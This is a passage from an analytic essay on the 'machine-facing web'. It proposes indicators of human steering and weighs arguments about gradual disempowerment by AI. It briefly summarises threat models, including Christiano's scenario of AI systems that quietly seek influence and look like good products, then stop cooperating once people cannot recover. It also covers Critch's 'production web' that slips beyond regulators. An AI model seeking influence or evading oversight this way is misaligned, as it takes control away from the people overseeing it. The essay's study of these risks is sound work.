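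*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for overall human influence, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong influence. It separates the present level from the probability that people will lose their influence permanently. That distinction also matters for the steering formula, because a score of 0.41 could reflect a temporary problem that people are fixing or a stage in a long decline. The scale does not specify whose influence counts. Average steering on the web could stay high even if publishers followed the wishes of people with good agents and ignored everyone else.

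Other proposals measure how independently agents work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user, and argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. A capable shopping agent could still ask its user before every purchase. The scale describes a product's design, so someone would still have to check how people use the product.

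Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated how often people were involved in Claude's actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message). Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

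The same study shows why counting approvals can mislead. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is close to what Philip Pettit calls virtual control. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, though as an AI company it also has a commercial interest in avoiding them. And a runner can't check whether her agent overlooked a better pair of shoes as easily as a programmer can test code.

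Governments could also monitor the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol. The share of downloads going to tools that change something, for example by editing a file or clicking a button, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers offering payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The payments work was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

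This method can give an early warning, since new tools often appear in public before large companies build them into their products. But a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, let alone that the agent did what its user wanted. Software and other IT work account for about 90% of the downloads. Stein also warns that the method will stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them. That may happen soon, since 62% of new servers in February 2026 showed signs of being built with AI help, up from 6% in January 2025.

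### Ten indicators

The table lists these measures along with others that would show more directly whether people still steer the web. Companies may privately hold the numbers for entries marked "no figure found".

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest value | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine access fees compared with revenue from human views | Whose reading pays publishers | No figure found | Fees overtake revenue from views and don't follow people's questions | Fees for pages fetched for a waiting user can follow human interest closely |
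| Orders with no human approval | How much buying goes ahead without a person's check | No figure found | The share grows while people stop reviewing or returning purchases | A standing order may be just what the buyer wants |
| Human-written pages withdrawn or left to decay | Whether people still find such pages worth maintaining | No figure found | Pages disappear on subjects that people still ask about | Owners also remove pages that are out of date |
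| Output compared with human uptake | Whether people use what AI helps to make | Commits up 180%, releases up 30%, no rise in use of new apps (Demirer and colleagues) | Output grows for years without more use | New products need time to find users |
| Length of delegation chains | How many handovers separate a person from an action | No figure found | Nobody can trace results back to an instruction | A long chain with good records may be safer than a short one without |
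| Agents' spending on other agents | How much trade has agents on both sides | No figure found | Spending keeps growing while sales to people fall | Agents may be buying parts of a service that a person ordered |
| User-triggered share of AI-bot page requests | How much machine reading serves a waiting user | 3.9% in October 2026 (Cloudflare data) | The share falls while people ask assistants more | Search crawlers also serve users, but less directly |
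| Agent actions with a person involved | How often people take part | At most 73% in early 2026 (Anthropic) | The share falls for actions that are hard to undo | People may approve without reading, or supervise well without approving |
| Share of tool downloads that let agents change things | How far agents have moved from reading to acting | 65% in February 2026 (Stein) | Growth spreads to high-stakes work without better supervision | Most downloads are for software work |
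| Servers with payment tools | How easily agents can spend money | 1,578 in February 2026 (Stein) | More of them pay without asking the user | A server may have no users |

No single row of the table would show that human attention had stopped steering the web. Suppose the publisher of the guide to wide shoes earns $300 a month from human views and $700 from machine access. The $700 could come from fees for each page fetched for a runner, or from one company's flat fee for the whole site. The first row would have the same value in both cases, but only the per-page fees would fall if runners lost interest.

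Convincing evidence would have to combine several measurements. For example, people's visits to pages about wide shoes and their questions about them might fall by half, while machines read as many of those pages as before, publishers wrote as many guides, and agents ordered as many pairs. Old contracts and unsold stock could explain a few months of this. If it continued for years in many markets, and people who noticed it tried and failed to change it, people would in practice no longer be steering those markets.

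### Who holds the data?

Different companies hold the records needed to estimate the terms in the formula. AI companies know what people ask and which pages their programs fetch in response, so they could estimate γ. Publishers know what they earn from human visits and machine access, and how they decide what to write, so they could help to estimate α and β. Cloudflare sees requests from both people and machines on many websites, but not the questions that led to them. An outsider would need data from both publishers and AI companies to multiply β by γ.

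Even AI companies have gaps in their records. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same task, so it can't follow an agent's work from start to finish outside its own products. This also makes delegation chains hard to measure, especially if they pass through several AI companies. The shoe company whose agent hires other agents might have to ask every firm in the chain for its records.

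Orders without human approval should be easier to count. Card networks and banks that receive payment mandates under Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* could publish a monthly total of purchases agents made while the customer was absent, without naming customers. The total would cover only purchases that use the protocol. Purchases made without approval would need a separate count, because an absent customer may have approved the exact purchase in advance.

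Weekly totals by subject would be enough to estimate γ. An AI company could publish how many questions it received about running shoes and how many pages its programs read about them, without revealing what any one person asked. Publishers could do the same for visits, income and new pages. Companies may refuse because such totals would help their competitors, and a regulator might then have to require publication. Until somebody publishes such data, the best independent evidence will probably come from places with unusually open records, such as Wikipedia, app stores and blockchains, but these may not be typical of the web.

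## Does the machine-facing web matter for AI risk?

The machine-facing web is relevant to gradual disempowerment, a danger in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step. Most research on catastrophic AI risk has little to do with search results or shopping agents, because it deals mainly with people who misuse AI, for example to build a biological weapon, and with AI systems that abruptly seize power. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument about gradual disempowerment in January 2025 and published it later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

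### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, without implying that these systems are fair or serve everyone. They think this alignment has two sources and that AI could weaken both.

One source is deliberate choice, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies or decide what to buy. The other is the systems' need for human work and thought. A customer can easily buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs people to spread it, which limits how much it can harm them. Kulveit and colleagues think this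 dependence matters more than deliberate choice, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and households without wages would have less to spend. Competition would push companies and states in this direction, since those that kept people involved in every decision would fall behind faster rivals. Some of the change could come early, as people stop learning skills for work they expect AI to take over. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. AI would also be better at exploiting incentives that are already bad for people, such as the rewards for addictive content.

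Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another until people can no longer command resources, influence what happens or, in the worst case, keep themselves alive. For example, if AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but put more strain on politics, because people would depend on the state for their living and the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes.

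### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the world. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year and people decide how to use $90 worth. Years later it produces $1,000 of goods a year and people decide how to use $180 worth. They control twice as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 18%.

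In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost four times as much, people with twice the money could buy only half as much of each.

Kulveit and colleagues give a cultural example of relative disempowerment. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

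Rentier states, which live on oil rents instead of taxes, are the usual political example. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose citizens have a fairly high standard of living but very little say in how the country is run. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a state's income does not by itself determine how much say its citizens have.

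Either kind of disempowerment could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts it as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Having formal authority doesn't prove that they still have such means. For example, Britain collects taxes in the name of the king, but he has no real say over them.

Under relative disempowerment, the runner might have more guides to wide shoes than she could read, while most web pages served purposes unrelated to people. Under absolute disempowerment, shops might drop their human-readable pages, and she might be unable to buy shoes without an agent whose terms she could not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues foresee parts of culture that people can enter only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

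### What the web can test

The web offers evidence on most steps of the argument, but much less on the later ones.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | What the web can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems serve people, but not automatically | Websites follow people's wants only where something ties them to people | They follow people's wants equally well without such ties | Whether whole economies and states do the same |
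| They serve people partly because they need them | Publishers that no longer need readers neglect them | Such publishers serve readers as well as before | What happens when nobody needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers |
| Replacing people weakens this | Human steering falls as agents take over reading and buying | Agents pass on people's wishes as well as clicks did | The effect of lost wages |
| AI exploits bad incentives more effectively | Sellers' AI learns to mislead buyers' agents faster than those agents learn to resist | Agents become harder to mislead than people | How AI would behave in police forces or armies |
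| Failures reinforce one another | Companies use profits from automated markets to weaken the rules on them | Courts, lawmakers and competitors keep correcting the markets | Whether correction still works when all these systems fail together |
| The loss could become permanent | At most, repeated failures to correct a problem | At most, successful corrections of small problems | Whether humanity as a whole could recover |

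Publishers offer an unusually clean test of the claim about need. A publisher whose income is a flat fee from an AI company resembles a small rentier state. If the owner of the shoe website received $1,000 a month whatever she published, she might let the guide to wide shoes go out of date. Researchers could compare publishers that have such contracts with similar ones that still earn their income from visits. If both groups served readers equally well for several years, that would be evidence that habit, pride or reputation can replace financial need.

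The evidence on bad incentives is mixed because some models resist manipulation by sellers much better than others. A fair test would follow attackers and defenders over several generations of models and include human shoppers for comparison.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes an extreme version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a battery company whose inventor wants to improve the world, whose workers want to support their families and whose chief executive wants a yacht. Algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, robots replace the workers, and an automated fund buys the company. It ends up making batteries only for trucks that carry materials between other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but is of no use to people.

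Alexander then argues against his own scenario. He reasons that people founded the first companies to sell things to people, and later companies sold things to those companies, so all demand should trace back to a person unless a closed loop forms by accident. His example is the pair of programs that raised the price of the book about flies. He could see no reason for anyone to pay for a loop on purpose, but the operators behind the circular x402 payments probably had one, which was to make their services look busy.

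Alexander was more worried about drift. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and the final customer, and each served the next one slightly badly, the mine's output might have little to do with what the customer wanted. The same drift could occur online in long chains of agents that hire other agents. Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to develop, because he thought superintelligent AI would change everything first.

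In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so people get better at achieving measurable goals faster than other goals. In his scenario, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces make people feel safer by hiding their failures. People notice and choose better measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to fix. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because for some time people really are getting richer.

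It is easy to find online measures that don't match what people want. For example, Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent on the site but showed them political posts they liked less. This alone doesn't confirm Christiano's prediction, because clicks have always been an imperfect measure. The evidence would be stronger if corrections stopped working and each new measure became misleading sooner than the last.

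The essay also describes a more violent ending, in which training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. These systems make themselves useful until a crisis leaves people unable to recover, and then stop cooperating. There could be little warning of this on the web, because the systems would look like good products until the crisis.

Carl Shulman doubted in the comments that the slower, halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align other systems and to reverse harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they could no longer do that, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Capable AI has existed for several years, yet the 2026 study of X found that the platform's ranking still promoted posts that went against users' values. That counts slightly against a quick reversal, though Shulman probably had much more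 powerful AI in mind. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put competition at the centre of his version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software learns to manage companies better than managers do, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They stop using banks because banks are too slow. Regulators can't follow what the companies do, and cheap goods make it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. People realise too late that the companies' goals conflict with human survival.

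Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as automating engineers before managers, but it always ends the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Making one company or one AI system behave well would therefore not be enough, because competition would keep rewarding the others.

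x402 is the closest online equivalent to Critch's trade outside the banks, but most of its payments on Base stayed within linked groups of wallets. Shopping agents, by contrast, pay with ordinary cards on pages built for people. Amazon's ban on outside agents is a better test of his theory. If agents become popular and Amazon loses customers until it has to lift the ban, that will look like the competitive pressure Critch describes. If Amazon can keep both the ban and its customers, companies have more freedom to refuse than he assumes. Agents currently make too few purchases to put much pressure on Amazon.

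### Would people really let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the gradual scenarios. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He accepts that both improve on older accounts by including politics, culture and the economy. His main objection is that they include only feedback loops in which every change makes the next harmful change more likely, and none that counteract the harm.

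He lists several things that could push back or send events down a different path:

- People act on how they interpret events, so a widespread belief that AI threatens them can change what happens, whether or not the belief is true. A false rumour about a bank can ruin it in the same way.
- They also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike partly over AI.
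- Early decisions can be hard to reverse. A British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge would become standard.
- Countries differ. Jedlička thinks the European Union may be better placed than the United States to absorb job losses.
- Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others resent them as a threat to their freedom.

Jedlička concludes that the future is more likely to branch, reverse or jump than to slide smoothly towards disempowerment. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's reaction to a technological breakthrough they expect, when that reaction is strong enough to redirect AI itself. A prediction that AI will take over could therefore help prevent it.

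Jedlička's objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. They argue that companies use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, countries that hold back fall behind, and AI-run security forces could stop a revolt before it starts. These are reasons to expect less resistance than in the past, but they don't establish that resistance would fail everywhere, which the claim of a "global and permanent" loss seems to require. English history also gives Jedlička some support, since the monarchy became ceremonial only after open conflict, including the execution of one king in 1649 and the overthrow of another in 1688.

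Many companies on the web are already pushing back. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, Amazon sued Perplexity, and x402's main facilitator started charging for payments. But most of these measures protect the income of publishers and sellers, whose interests can conflict with those of readers and buyers. Amazon's ban may slow automation, but it may also prevent the runner's agent from finding her a better price.

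Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He grants that his framework is not a predictive model and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. Events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

A different objection is that better AI could solve the problem. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Davidson also asks why people could not deal with problems as they emerge. He guesses that the risks from gradual disempowerment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

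Kulveit had already answered similar objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He compares some of them to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else. When people hear that workers may lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may stop caring, they reply that culture and democracy will hold it accountable. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture could all stop needing people at the same time.

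Kulveit asks whom an aligned AI would be aligned to. A large company or a government, rather than the runner, builds the model, and weaker AI may already have changed that institution's goals. Muse is a modest example, since Meta hopes to earn fees on what its users buy. This is a strong answer to the idea that alignment makes the problem disappear, but a weaker one to Davidson's point about timing, because institutions that have changed for the worse can sometimes change back.

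Kulveit, a proponent of the argument, agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if AI does not seize control quickly first. Estimates of how likely gradual disempowerment is vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Such estimates are personal judgements, and nothing measured on the web comes close to confirming or refuting them.

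### From the web to the world

The web is a reasonable place to start looking because it changes quickly and leaves detailed records. It also influences what people believe and how they vote. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further.

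*Memetic Capture* also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 book chapter for this. The Twitter audit can't support the claim about elections, because it did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

Disempowerment could also begin while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams could drive out people who work without AI by working faster, even if what they produce fits human values less well. The web may be an early case, because many new pages combine human and machine writing. The evidence that these pages are less accurate is mixed.

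The strongest reason to doubt that the machine-facing web matters for AI risk is that people who leave browsing and shopping to agents keep their income, property and votes. A runner whose agent reads every page and chooses every pair of shoes still has her wage, savings and vote, and she can use them to change the rules for agents. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on people losing their economic value as workers, which can happen with or without a machine-facing web.

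Online shopping is also a small part of the economy. Bain's highest forecast for 2030 has agents accounting for $500 billion of American online sales. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so at 70% consumer spending comes to about $21 trillion:

$0.5 trillion ÷ $21 trillion ≈ 2.4%

Earlier automated markets give further reason for doubt. Software has traded shares and run advertising auctions for decades, often faster than people could follow. It has caused expensive accidents, such as Knight Capital's, but people still own the companies and write the rules. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices move too fast.

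These precedents are less reassuring if AI can replace people in many roles at once. The traders' programs still needed engineers, investors and regulators. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the worst institutions of the past depended on people, who could therefore influence them or bring them down. Automated trading shows that people can hand over one role safely enough, but not what would happen if they handed over nearly all of them.

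### A cause, a warning or a testing ground

The machine-facing web could matter for AI risk as a *cause* of disempowerment. The economic route looks weak for now because agents spend so little. The cultural route is more plausible. If assistants answer questions without sending people to newspapers, some newspapers may close, and voters may know less about what their governments do. A company whose assistant answers most political questions could also influence opinion directly. Each step is possible, but the evidence so far is mainly about the loss of visits, and readers may find much of what they lose elsewhere.

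As a *warning sign*, the web is more useful, provided that people watch the right things. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that society is heading for disempowerment. She expects online markets to stop following people's wants in 80% of the futures that end that way, and in 50% of those that don't, since markets can go wrong for many reasons. If she then sees this happen, her estimate should rise only a little:

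(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 15%

Now suppose she instead sees people try for years to correct those markets and fail. She expected this in 60% of the bad futures but only 10% of the others:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases matters. Failed attempts to correct a problem would be much more alarming than the problem itself. A healthy web would be only limited reassurance, since people could lose influence in workplaces or government while shops still sold them what they wanted.

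The machine-facing web probably matters most for AI risk as a place to try remedies. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who welcomed their paper, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution either. On the web, people can test parts of a solution cheaply and reverse them if they fail.

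Kulveit and colleagues' suggestions include AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully, human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI's revenues. Shopping agents are an early, rather crude kind of delegate. A company could have some of its shopping agents ask about preferences users didn't mention, then check whether those users return fewer purchases. Websites that charge crawlers by the token could show whether AI companies respond by reading less, paying more or disguising their crawlers.

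That last experiment would also help assess the token tax, a tax on AI use. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should adopt it before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. But a state living on such a tax would come to resemble a rentier state, so the tax could weaken that incentive further. Much would depend on whether citizens had secured firm rights to the revenue beforehand.

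Evasion is likely to be a problem for any of these remedies. Kulveit and colleagues note that limits on AI usually sacrifice something valuable, which gives companies a reason to get around them. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant for Amazon suggests this. They also warn that countries that restrict AI may lose ground to those that don't, and they see such limits mostly as stopgaps.

A successful test on the web would also have had help from outside institutions. The charge on x402 payments seems to have worked because a company could decide to stop covering the costs. Spending limits work because banks enforce them, and courts can order a company to change its agent. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, banks, courts and governments would also have stopped depending on people.
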